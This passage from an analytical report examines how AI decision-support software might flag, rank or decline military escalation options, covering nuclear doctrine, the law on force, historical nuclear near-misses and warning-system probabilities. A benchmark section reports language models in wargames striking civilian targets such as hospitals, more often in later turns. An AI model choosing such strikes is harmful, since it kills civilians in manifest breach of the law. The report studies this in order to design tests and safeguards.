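| Common core with national additions | Flags the strike, then withholds it under North's pledge | Flags the strike but leaves it on the list |

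A single threshold for all countries is the easiest to test, and a government cannot loosen it by rewriting its doctrine. But if the threshold is any first use of nuclear weapons, it matches North's policy and conflicts with South's. China and India could adopt it without changing their declared positions, while Russia, Pakistan, France, Britain and the United States would have to accept software that contradicts theirs. South might also fear that if North knew about the rule, it would take South's nuclear threat less seriously. South's ministry would probably buy a different model, which might attach no warnings at all.

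Thresholds based on the adversary's doctrine are closer to RAND's definition of escalation. They also explain why the two models treat the counterattack differently. South regards the island as its territory and might answer a conventional attack there with nuclear weapons, whereas North has promised not to. Both models flag the nuclear strike because either adversary could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

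This second approach relies too heavily on what governments say. It rewards a state for announcing a low threshold, and it treats a no-first-use pledge as proof that conventional attacks are safe, even those on nuclear forces. It also gives little guidance when the adversary is deliberately vague. Russia's text, for example, lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of a response among its principles.

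The third approach starts from the few points on which the doctrines overlap. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That sentence is too general for a program to apply, but two narrower rules have some support:

- *Nuclear use of any size crosses a grave threshold.* France holds that any nuclear use would fundamentally change a conflict. Russia's principles draw no line between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, as the state news agency TASS points out.
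- *So does an attack on nuclear forces or their command systems.* Russia lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among its conditions, and the United States made a similar threat in 2018. Mazarr and colleagues expect threats to China's nuclear forces or command to provoke its strongest military response, though not necessarily a nuclear one.

Each state could then add its own rules, as long as they did not remove a core warning. North would add its pledge, so its model would leave the strike out of the options it shows. South would add the conditions under which its officials may consider a strike, and its model would show the option with the core warning and the doubtful premises attached. The second approach would still supply further warnings, such as the one about North's counterattack.

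Even a small core would be hard to negotiate. China argues in its white paper that nuclear-armed states differ too much for any risk-reduction measure to apply to all of them, and in the same passage it calls on the others to abandon deterrence based on first use. That argument is about agreements between governments, but China might apply it to software too. However, China also endorsed the 2022 statement and led work with the other four powers on two editions of a glossary of nuclear terms. Shared definitions would at least help two programs recognise the same act.

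The third approach seems the most workable, because it gives both staffs the same warning and shows which national rule caused any remaining difference. Its main weakness is that South writes its own additions and could loosen them during a war. South would probably also keep them secret, for the same reason France keeps its red lines unclear. Even if both states adopted the core, North's staff would not know which nuclear options South's model was still allowed to show.

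## Unlawful escalation and reckless escalation as separate grounds

International law would apply to every option on South's list of permitted nuclear options, even if South kept the list secret. The law gives a decision-support system another possible ground for objecting, and governments have already negotiated most of the texts. But a test for legality can't replace the test for recklessness, because a lawful act can run a grave risk that the stakes do not justify. An unlawful act can also be quite safe for the state that commits it.

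### When a state may use force

The United Nations Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that invokes this right must report its actions to the Council immediately. Customary law, which binds states through settled practice rather than a treaty, also requires defensive force to be necessary to respond to the attack and proportional to it.

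The legality of the strike on the battery depends heavily on its purpose. If the battery is likely to fire on the next patrol flight, destroying it may be necessary to protect the crew. If the government only wants to punish the rival, the strike is an armed reprisal. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) states that armed reprisals in peacetime "are considered to be unlawful". An escalation ladder would put both strikes on the same rung.

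The Court also held that a threat of force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A state may therefore warn that it will defend its aircraft, but may not threaten force to take territory. The twelve-hour ultimatum to leave the disputed waters is hard to defend under this rule, unless the rival's presence there amounts to an armed attack.

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, adopted in 1974, lists acts such as invasion, bombardment, blockade and attacks on another state's forces. It treats the first use of force in breach of the Charter as prima facie evidence of aggression, which counts as proof unless other circumstances outweigh it. Software could easily record who fired first, but that would not settle the case of the patrol aircraft. The battery fired first, and the rival would reply that the aircraft had entered its airspace. Whether it had depends on who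 owns the water. The Security Council has not built up rulings that might help, and a legal history, the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, notes that the Council has rarely if ever used the definition.

### What a state may attack

Other rules apply once fighting starts, and they bind both sides regardless of who was right to fight. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, forces may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker in doubt about a normally civilian building, such as a school, must presume it is civilian.

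Proportionality has a different meaning here than in self-defence. It bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The substation that powers both the battery and a town has to pass both tests. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, stresses that such infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it meets both parts of the definition. Even if the substation meets them, the staff must weigh the harm to the town's hospital against the military advantage.

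Several nuclear-armed states are not parties to the protocol. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Pakistan never ratified it, and India and Israel never signed it. But the Court held that the fundamental humanitarian rules bind every state, whichever treaties it has ratified, so a program could apply those rules to all of them.

### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons

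The General Assembly had asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered with an advisory opinion, which does not bind states. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive ban in treaties or customary law. They agreed unanimously that any nuclear use must comply with the Charter and should be compatible with the law of armed conflict.

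The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion, records that the judges split seven to seven on the most important paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. That paragraph holds that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not say whether it would be lawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph had also rejected the finding that no general ban exists, so the tie doesn't mean that half the Court wanted to give states more freedom.

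The exception the Court left open is close to Russia's 2020 condition for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack, and narrower than Russia's 2024 condition.

The Court also found it unnecessary to quantify the risk of escalation, though it told states to bear that risk in mind. Some states had argued that a nuclear exchange was so likely to escalate that nuclear use could never be proportionate. The judges observed that no state defending limited nuclear use had explained what would justify it or whether it would tend to lead to all-out use. An official cannot use the opinion to judge whether a limited strike would stay limited, so a legal check cannot replace a test for recklessness.

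### Four cases

| | Prudent, or unlikely to escalate | Reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | An escort jams a missile that is flying towards the patrol aircraft | To stop repeated attacks on its aircraft, a state destroys the battery's radar, which also warns of nuclear attack |
| Unlawful | A strong state seizes an uninhabited islet from a neighbour with no army and no allies | A state threatens to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's port city unless the rival gives up the disputed water |

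Jamming the missile stops an attack that is under way and harms nobody.

In the radar case, suppose that the battery has fired on three flights over international waters, that the rival refuses to stop and that no civilians live nearby. The radar is a military objective, and the state is defending itself. But striking the radar is reckless because the state could have ended the attacks just as well by hitting the launchers, a safer option that would have left the rival's missile warning intact.

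The radar strike might be unlawful too, since force is arguably necessary only if nothing milder would work. But both options use force against the same battery, and it is not clear that necessity requires the state to choose the target that alarms its rival less. The rule on proportionality in attack doesn't settle the matter either. It covers civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", and those words don't easily describe a small chance that the rival will decide to launch nuclear weapons. If courts came to count escalation risk under either rule, fewer acts would be both lawful and reckless.

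Seizing the islet violates the UN Charter, and under the General Assembly's definition of aggression, no consideration of any kind can justify it. A test for recklessness alone would still allow the seizure, because the neighbour can only protest. The threat against the port city is unlawful because carrying it out would make civilians the object of attack, and it is also reckless because the threat itself could lead the rival to strike first.

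### Why the responses might differ

An escalation is unlawful if the state is not permitted to do it, and reckless if it runs too much danger for what is at stake. The difference matters because ministers may have information that the model lacks. In the radar case, they may know that a second radar covers the same approach, or they may value the patrols more highly than the model's assessment reflected. Flagging the danger lets them take this into account when they decide. In the islet case, secret intelligence about the neighbour's weakness would not make the seizure lawful. The neighbour's consent would, but the staff could give the model that information. Declining to recommend the seizure therefore withholds little that a government could properly use.

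A model that followed this reasoning mechanically would refuse to help with a bloodless landing on a rock but only attach a warning to an act that might start a nuclear war. Suppose the radar strike carried a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war. If winning and conceding matter equally, Powell's formula allows the strike only if disaster is less than about 5.7 times as bad as the stake (2 ÷ 0.3 − 1). No minister could plausibly say that when the stake is a patrol route. A system that still ranked the strike first, with a warning underneath, would give bad advice even though the strike was lawful. A flag is therefore the usual response to recklessness, but an extreme risk can justify declining to help even when the act is lawful.

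The two findings should also appear separately, so that a confident "lawful" cannot offset a grave warning about the radar.

### Contested law

Governments have long disagreed about anticipatory self-defence, which is force used before an attack has begun. On a strict reading, the words "if an armed attack occurs" rule it out. Others argue that the Charter preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack. Suppose the battery's crew is loading missiles an hour before the next patrol flight. It could be argued that striking the battery then is lawful, but it would be much harder to defend a strike made because the rival might buy better missiles next year.

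Anticipatory self-defence also creates a problem specific to decision support, because the legal claim rests on a forecast. If a model overstates the chance that the rival is about to attack, an unprovoked strike looks like self-defence and waiting looks more dangerous, so the same error would weaken the checks for both unlawfulness and recklessness. The software should therefore show the evidence that an attack is imminent and not treat its own forecast as proof.

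One practical check, before anyone approves the option, would be to draft the report that Article 51 requires. The draft would have to identify the armed attack, who carried it out, why only force would stop it and what limits the force would have. Real reports do not always do this. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Finucane, 2026), by a former State Department lawyer, argues that the American letter to the Security Council about the attack on Iran failed to identify a legal basis. A language model can write a persuasive letter for almost anything, so an empty "armed attack" field would be more informative than the quality of the prose.

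Third states complicate the law further, and a program that modelled only two governments would overlook them. *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (Finucane and Ingber, 2026) argues that American attacks on neutral ships during the blockade of Iran point to Charter violations against four countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Even the “Good Guys” Do Not Always Get Everything Right* (2026) examines Ukraine's November attack on two Russian vessels at the Libyan port of Benghazi, which also involved Libya's rights.

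### Whether a model should judge the law for a government

Many officials would object that a model should not make these judgments. A government has its own lawyers, who answer to ministers and can read secret intelligence. If a model refused to rank an option because of a disputed reading of Article 51, its developer, perhaps a foreign company, would in effect be deciding when that government may defend itself.

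This objection is convincing for arguable violations, where the model should answer, flag the dispute and set out the main positions. It is much weaker for manifest violations, because a model can decline to recommend bombing a hospital to frighten a town without taking sides in any legal controversy.

International criminal law already uses the word "manifest". A leader commits the crime of aggression only if the act's character, gravity and scale make it a manifest violation of the Charter. *Definition of the crime of aggression*, on crimeofaggression.info, takes this to mean only the most serious cases. States also agreed, in an understanding reprinted in The Advocate, that none of the three components is enough by itself. The seizure of the islet is plainly unlawful, but it might be too small to meet this standard.

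That threshold is too high for software because it is used to decide when to prosecute a leader, so it measures seriousness as well as clarity. The officials' objection is about clarity. A better test would be whether any plausible fact, or any legal theory that a government has openly defended, would make the act lawful. No such fact or theory exists for the islet without the neighbour's consent, but several exist for the strike on a battery that is loading its missiles. Counting only theories that governments had defended before the crisis would stop officials from inventing one to get past the software, though a state could still prepare by announcing a convenient theory in peacetime.

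### How often models choose unlawful targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, October 2025) adapted the simulations by Rivera and colleagues to measure legal risk. In the scenario, a state called Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour Eastland. One model plays all six nations for 14 turns, and each nation can take up to three actions per turn, plus messages. The 30 available actions include five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals. Three models each played 30 games, split equally between settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

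| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per game | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on each of turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on each of turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

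Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions, since six nations could take up to 252 actions in a game. But each one was a manifest violation, and the menu described the harm plainly, so misidentified targets don't explain them. The dual-use strikes are harder to judge. Drinkall points out that the law has no "dual-use" category, and that many of these strikes could be lawful after a proper assessment.

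Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because the values were fixed, the rise means the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target. The values are rough, since each is the average of three of the deadliest comparable events in a conflict database.

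The setting may have encouraged attacks, because half of the actions on the menu were strikes and the prompts did not mention the law. The study had no human comparison group, and newer models have replaced all three that it tested. The increase over time is probably the most useful result for a ministry. Drinkall contrasts this approach with earlier work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful orders and counted refusals. A model could refuse such an order in its first answer and still choose to strike a hospital on the twelfth day of a war.

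The benchmark covers only conduct in war. If Oceana had bombed nothing but Eastland's airbases, it would have scored zero for civilian strikes, even though its surprise attack would very probably have been aggression. A ministry would need a separate test of whether a model detects that its own side has no right to start the war.

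## Testing the criteria on historical nuclear near-misses

A ministry can also test the criteria themselves by applying them to real crises in which a government might have used nuclear weapons. For each case, testers write a file containing only what officials knew at the time, apply the criteria to it, and record which acts the criteria flag. They count a miss when no criterion flags a dangerous act, and a false alarm when a criterion flags an act that provoked no dangerous reaction.

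Some near-misses arose from a dangerous act, such as harassing a submarine, which software could have flagged beforehand. Others arose from a false report of an attack. Checking possible responses against the criteria does not help much in those cases, because retaliation can look justified if the report is assumed to be true. The software has to test the evidence for the report before it evaluates any response.

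### Acts that software could have flagged

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American forces hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the US Navy did not know such submarines carried a nuclear torpedo. B-59 surfaced that night with exhausted batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, later described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells fired around the boat.

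According to testimony collected by the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed Savitsky, and Arkhipov, who could see that the Americans were only signalling, calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. How close this came to a launch is uncertain. Arkhipov's account does not mention an order to use the torpedo, and the men who reported one did not witness the exchange on the conning tower.

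An entanglement check would probably have missed the torpedo. But a test of how the act would look to the adversary would have flagged the gunfire and low passes, since a submarine crew could easily take them for an attack. Washington had issued a notice explaining its signals, but American staff could not be sure the crew had seen it. The test's warning would have been correct, but it would have understated the danger because it did not account for the torpedo.

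On the same day, an American U-2 plane collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over the Soviet far east. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home. The U-2 returned safely. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

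The criteria would have missed the flight because it was a routine mission, not a proposed response to the crisis, so nobody would have asked the software to assess it. Software with a fixed line on an escalation ladder could have flagged the decision to send the fighters, but only if it had data on which missiles they carried.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise of its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year the exercise used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness to general alert. The Soviet 4th Air Army went on alert. According to an American intelligence memo republished by the National Security Archive (2025), the alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response.

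The novelty check would have flagged the changes to the exercise. The crisis-stability test would have flagged an American alert in response to the Soviet one, because it could have convinced Soviet commanders that an attack was coming. The second flag might have mattered more if Perroots had been better informed. Chatham House, a British policy institute, quotes him later admitting that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known the scale of the Soviet alert.

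Historians still disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". An article in War on the Rocks objects that people who call the exercise a near miss focus on one passage in Perroots's memo. The available Politburo records do not mention the exercise, and several senior Soviet officials later denied knowing of any preparations to pre-empt a NATO attack. Even if Soviet leaders were calm, their air force in Europe could have reacted dangerously to an American alert.

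The most recent case began with an accidental launch on 9 March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, damaging a wall but injuring nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. India first blamed a technical malfunction. Its air force later told a court that a convoy commander had failed to ensure that the missiles' combat connectors were disconnected before a move, according to Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*. The Pakistani researcher Kazmi rejects the accident account and thinks a deliberate launch is most likely.

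If India's launch of a missile into Pakistan was an accident, no test of recommendations could have stopped it. But India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, leaving Pakistan to guess what the missile meant, and software could have flagged the decision to wait. TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* (2022) reports that both countries handled the incident calmly.

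### False reports of an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Early news stories blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) instead describes test software whose simulated attack somehow reached the live display, a failure that NORAD could not reproduce exactly. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

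*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have picked them up were working normally and detected none. Officers noticed anomalies like this within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received a preliminary warning, which may explain part of the difference.

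According to a well-known account by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, the 1979 alarm led to a 3 a.m. call to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The call was probably about a later alarm. PBS reports that the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980. A faulty chip produced false missile counts that night from about 2:26 a.m., according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980).

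Software that treated the 1979 display as accurate would have put the chance of a Soviet attack close to 100 per cent, and the crisis-stability formula would then have favoured striking. An evidence check would have compared the display with the sensors and found the contradiction. Looking for an odd pattern would have worked in 1980, when the missile counts changed at random. It would have been much less useful in 1979 because the display simulated a full-scale attack, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains.

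The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it came from the sensors themselves. The satellite warning indicated five American missiles and carried the highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked other satellites, and their readings matched. He still reported a false alarm, partly because no radar had confirmed the launches and he thought a first strike would involve far more missiles. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

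An evidence check that counted matching satellite reports would have failed, because similar sensors can make the same mistake. A better check would have required confirmation from a different kind of sensor, as the American system did with satellites and radar. Reliability ratings are also weak evidence. In October 1979 an American radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). Hart and Goldwater explain that the radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

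It is unclear how close Petrov's alarm came to causing a launch. Some accounts suggest that the warning went to the Soviet general staff automatically. Chatham House believes Soviet forces would have waited until they were under attack, but a CIA study published by the National Security Archive describes launch on warning as Soviet doctrine.

In January 1995, a Russian radar misidentified a Norwegian research rocket as an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch the month before, but the radar operators did not know about it. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, rated the incident 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached President Yeltsin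 that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the opening of his nuclear briefcase the next day.

Software connected only to the radar would have lacked the most useful evidence, Norway's letter. Even with the letter, matching the radar detection to the announced launch would have required care, because the notice covered almost four weeks and a real missile could have come from the same direction during that time.

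### The results

These results are judgements about what each criterion would have flagged, not the output of a working program.

| Case | Source of danger | Relevant check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Act: harassing the submarine | Adversary's perception | Flagged, but without the nuclear risk |
| U-2, 1962 | Act: routine flight near Soviet territory | None, as nobody proposed it as an option | Missed |
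| U-2, 1962 | Act: sending fighters with nuclear missiles | Fixed line | Flagged if the software knew their weapons |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Act: adding new features to the exercise | Novelty | Flagged |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Act: a possible American alert in response | Crisis stability | Flagged |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Act: accidental launch | None | Missed |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Act: waiting to explain the launch | Adversary's perception | Flagged |
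| NORAD, 1979 | Report: mass missile attack | Evidence | Contradicted by sensors |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Report: five missiles | Evidence | Unconfirmed by radar |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Report: one missile | Evidence | Explained if the software had the letter |

The criteria flag five of the seven acts, assuming the software had information about the fighters' missiles. They miss the two that never reached officials as options. A ministry could reduce misses like the U-2 flight by having the software review routine flights and exercises when a crisis begins.

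Testers can check for false alarms by applying the same criteria to protective moves in these episodes. The crisis-stability test would have flagged the launch of the American command post in 1979 and the order for bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, since either might have alarmed Moscow. Neither is known to have led to a Soviet military response, so both flags would count as false alarms. But testers cannot estimate from famous near-misses how often the criteria would flag harmless acts. For that, they would need a large sample of ordinary flights, exercises and deployments.

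### How often a warning means an attack

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. The chance that a warning is real is:

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

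Over ten million such days, there would be 990 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. A warning would therefore mean an attack about 9 per cent of the time.

The answer depends heavily on the prior, the estimated chance of an attack before the warning arrives. Political tension raises the prior even if the sensors work as before.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|
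| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

Tension was high when Petrov's alarm sounded, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that they mistook for an American spy plane. The superpowers were in no comparable confrontation at the time of the 1979 alarm. Stanford's Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials facing the 1979 alarm at a tenser time might have launched bombers or done something worse.

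The prior has to cover the right event and period. *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) discusses an American intelligence assessment that put the likelihood of Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022 at 50 per cent or higher. If a program used 50 per cent as the chance of an attack on a single day, it would treat a warning as 99.9 per cent certain to be real. Spread evenly over 90 days, the same estimate is about 0.8 per cent a day, and a warning would be real about 88 per cent of the time. Even 88 per cent would be too high for a warning of an attack on the United States, because the assessment concerned Russian nuclear use in general.

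A second, independent sensor can offset much of the effect of tension. Suppose a radar with the same accuracy should detect the missiles but detects nothing. At a prior of 1 in 100, the chance of an attack falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it falls from 9 to 0.1 per cent. The second sensor helps only once it should be able to detect the missiles. American radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minute would be little evidence against an attack.

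Warning systems have produced many alerts when no attack was under way. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor data between January 1979 and June 1980. They counted another 147 about possible threats to North America, or roughly two a week. Four incidents led to a higher-level threat assessment, and none led to a conference with the president. Because alerts are this common, software should show officials the prior behind its estimate, so they can see how much of the estimate comes from the sensors and how much from the political situation.

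### Limits of history as a test

Seven acts are too few to measure how reliable the criteria are. Even if they were a random sample, flagging five of the seven would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent. Several also come from the same crisis, so they are not independent.

Hindsight makes the criteria look better than they are. Anyone scoring Petrov's case knows that the missiles did not exist, and may give too much weight to the clues that pointed that way. Scorers should therefore not know how each case ended. The test set also needs real attacks, because a program that called every warning false would classify all three false reports correctly but miss a real attack. These should include small attacks that contradict Petrov's assumption that a first strike must be large.

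These cases are also subject to survival bias. None ended in nuclear war, so historians cannot compare them with similar crises that did, and they disagree about what these outcomes show. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. Chatham House argues that the world has been lucky and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Both views could be right, since the people in charge may have been careful and still needed luck.

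The record is also incomplete, so a country with few known near-misses may have just kept them secret more successfully. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years. In 2025 the US State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from an official history it had already published.

Language models are also hard to test on these cases because their training data probably includes accounts of Petrov and Arkhipov. A model that recognises the story can give the right answer without assessing the evidence. Changing the names and dates may not prevent this, since details such as five missiles and a doubtful duty officer are easy to recognise.

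Testers therefore need new cases in matched pairs. In one case, two satellites report three missiles, but a working radar that should see them detects nothing. The other case is identical except that the radar confirms all three. A model should pass only if it flags the first report as doubtful and treats the second as credible, because always giving the same answer would get half the cases right but none of the pairs. Testers can also compare the model's scores on famous and new cases to estimate how much its answers depend on memorization. They would have to keep the new cases private, or later models could be trained on them too.

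## When to answer, flag or decline, and how to require an off-ramp

A model that passes such tests still needs a rule for turning results into a response. One workable procedure is to run every option through seven checks.

| Check | Question | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does a different kind of source confirm the report behind the option? | Testing the criteria on historical nuclear near-misses |
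| Law | Would any plausible fact or openly defended legal theory make the act lawful? | Unlawful escalation and reckless escalation as separate grounds |
| Threshold | Is the rival likely to think a line has been crossed? | Why escalation depends on what the adversary perceives |
| First-strike incentive | Does the option make waiting look more dangerous to either side? | Crisis stability and the incentive to strike first |
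| Entanglement | Could it damage nuclear forces, or the sensors and links they need? | Conventional strikes that endanger nuclear forces |
| Justification | Do the stakes justify the risk over the whole conflict? | What separates reckless escalation from calculated brinkmanship |
| Safer alternative | Would a less dangerous option achieve about as much? | What separates reckless escalation from calculated brinkmanship |

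The evidence check comes first, but the software should run all seven checks on every option, because an official who overrules one objection needs to see the rest.

An option that passes gets a plain answer. States sometimes have good reason to escalate, so if an option only crosses a threshold, the software names the line in its description and does not flag it. A failed or uncertain result on any other check leads to a flag. The model declines to recommend an option in three cases:

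- the act is manifestly unlawful
- the act is irreversible and rests on a report of an attack that other sensors contradict
- the risk is so high that no plausible view of the stakes would justify it.

Officials would have to define "no plausible view" before a crisis. For disputes that don't threaten the state's survival, they might tell the model to decline any option that would be worth its risk only if nuclear war were less than 20 times as bad as losing the dispute.

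### Four options for the missile battery

Suppose it is the morning after the battery destroyed the patrol aircraft. The government's own radar and an infrared satellite both show the missile leaving the battery, but nobody knows who ordered the launch. The battery stands on the rival's coast, and its crew has since locked on to a second flight, which turned back. Both states have nuclear weapons. The officer wants to make the patrols safe again within a month and is considering four options:

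- an armed escort that stays outside the battery's range, with notice to the rival beforehand
- a missile strike on the launchers
- a missile strike on the radar, which has a 90 per cent chance of serving the rival's nuclear early-warning network
- a twelve-hour ultimatum to leave the disputed water or lose a port city, with nuclear bombers on alert.

For the justification check, ministers have put nuclear war at 200 times as bad as losing the patrol route, and they value winning and conceding equally. If an option has only a chance *s* of working, and *D* is how many times worse disaster is than the stake, Powell's limit becomes:

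*r* ≤ 2*s* / (*D* + 2*s* − 1)

The staff gives the escort a 50 per cent chance of working, each strike 60 per cent and the ultimatum 30 per cent. These numbers and the risks in the table are invented.

| Check | Escort | Launcher strike | Radar strike | Ultimatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sufficient | Sufficient | Sufficient | Weak, as it assumes the rival's capital ordered the launch |
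| Law | Lawful | Arguable | Arguable | Manifestly unlawful |
| Threshold | Probably none | First attack on the rival's soil | First attack on the rival's soil | Threat to a city |
| First-strike incentive | Little change | Rival's fear rises | Rival's fear rises and its warning weakens | Both sides' fear rises |
| Entanglement | None | Possible, if a missile goes astray | Probable | Unknown, as the port may serve submarines |
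| Risk of nuclear war | 0.01–0.1% | 0.1–1% | 1–10% | 5–30% |
| Limit | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Safer alternative | None found | Possibly the escort | Launcher strike | All the others |
| Response | Answer | Flag | Flag as reckless | Decline |

The estimated risk of the launcher strike ranges from below the limit to above it, so the checks cannot determine whether to attack. The flag shown to ministers should include this explanation.

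Even at the low end of its estimated risk range, the radar strike is justified only if nuclear war is at most about 120 times as bad as losing the route. A minister could believe that, so the model doesn't withhold the option. But hitting the launchers would work just as well at a tenth of the risk, so the model labels the radar strike reckless and ranks it lower.

The ultimatum would be worth its risk only if nuclear war were at most about 12 times as bad as losing the route. The model would therefore decline to recommend the ultimatum even if it were lawful, and should give the officer both reasons. It can still forecast how the rival would respond, because the officer may need that forecast to argue against an ultimatum.

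### What a useful flag contains

"This option carries escalation risks" is true of nearly every military option, so it gives the officer no reason to change anything. A useful flag names the fact that creates the danger, how that fact could lead to escalation, how reliable and recent the evidence is, and what would reduce the risk. For the launcher strike, it might read:

> The launchers stand 400 metres from a radar that probably serves the rival's nuclear early-warning network (high confidence, satellite report from May). A missile that lands wide could blind part of the network, and the rival might put its nuclear forces on alert. Smaller warheads would reduce this risk. An announced escort might restore the patrols without a strike.

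The officer can check each of these sentences. If a newer report shows that the radar has moved, the warning no longer applies and the officer can see why.

### The missile trade of 1962

An off-ramp is an option that lets a side stop or step back with consequences it can accept. The best-known one ended the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile battery in Cuba shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot. The officers who fired did not have Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to destroy the battery responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off.

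That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy told him that the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. The United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow never called their removal part of a deal. He added that if the Soviets did not remove their missile bases, the Americans would remove them. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day.

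Four things made this off-ramp usable. The United States gave up little, because the Jupiters were obsolete and submarines could take over their role. Both leaders could save face, since Khrushchev could say he had protected Cuba and Kennedy did not appear to trade away an ally's defences under threat. Kennedy had left time for a reply by choosing a quarantine over an air strike and by not retaliating for the downed U-2. Finally, Dobrynin provided a private channel. Formal messages took so long that Khrushchev had his answer read out on Moscow radio.

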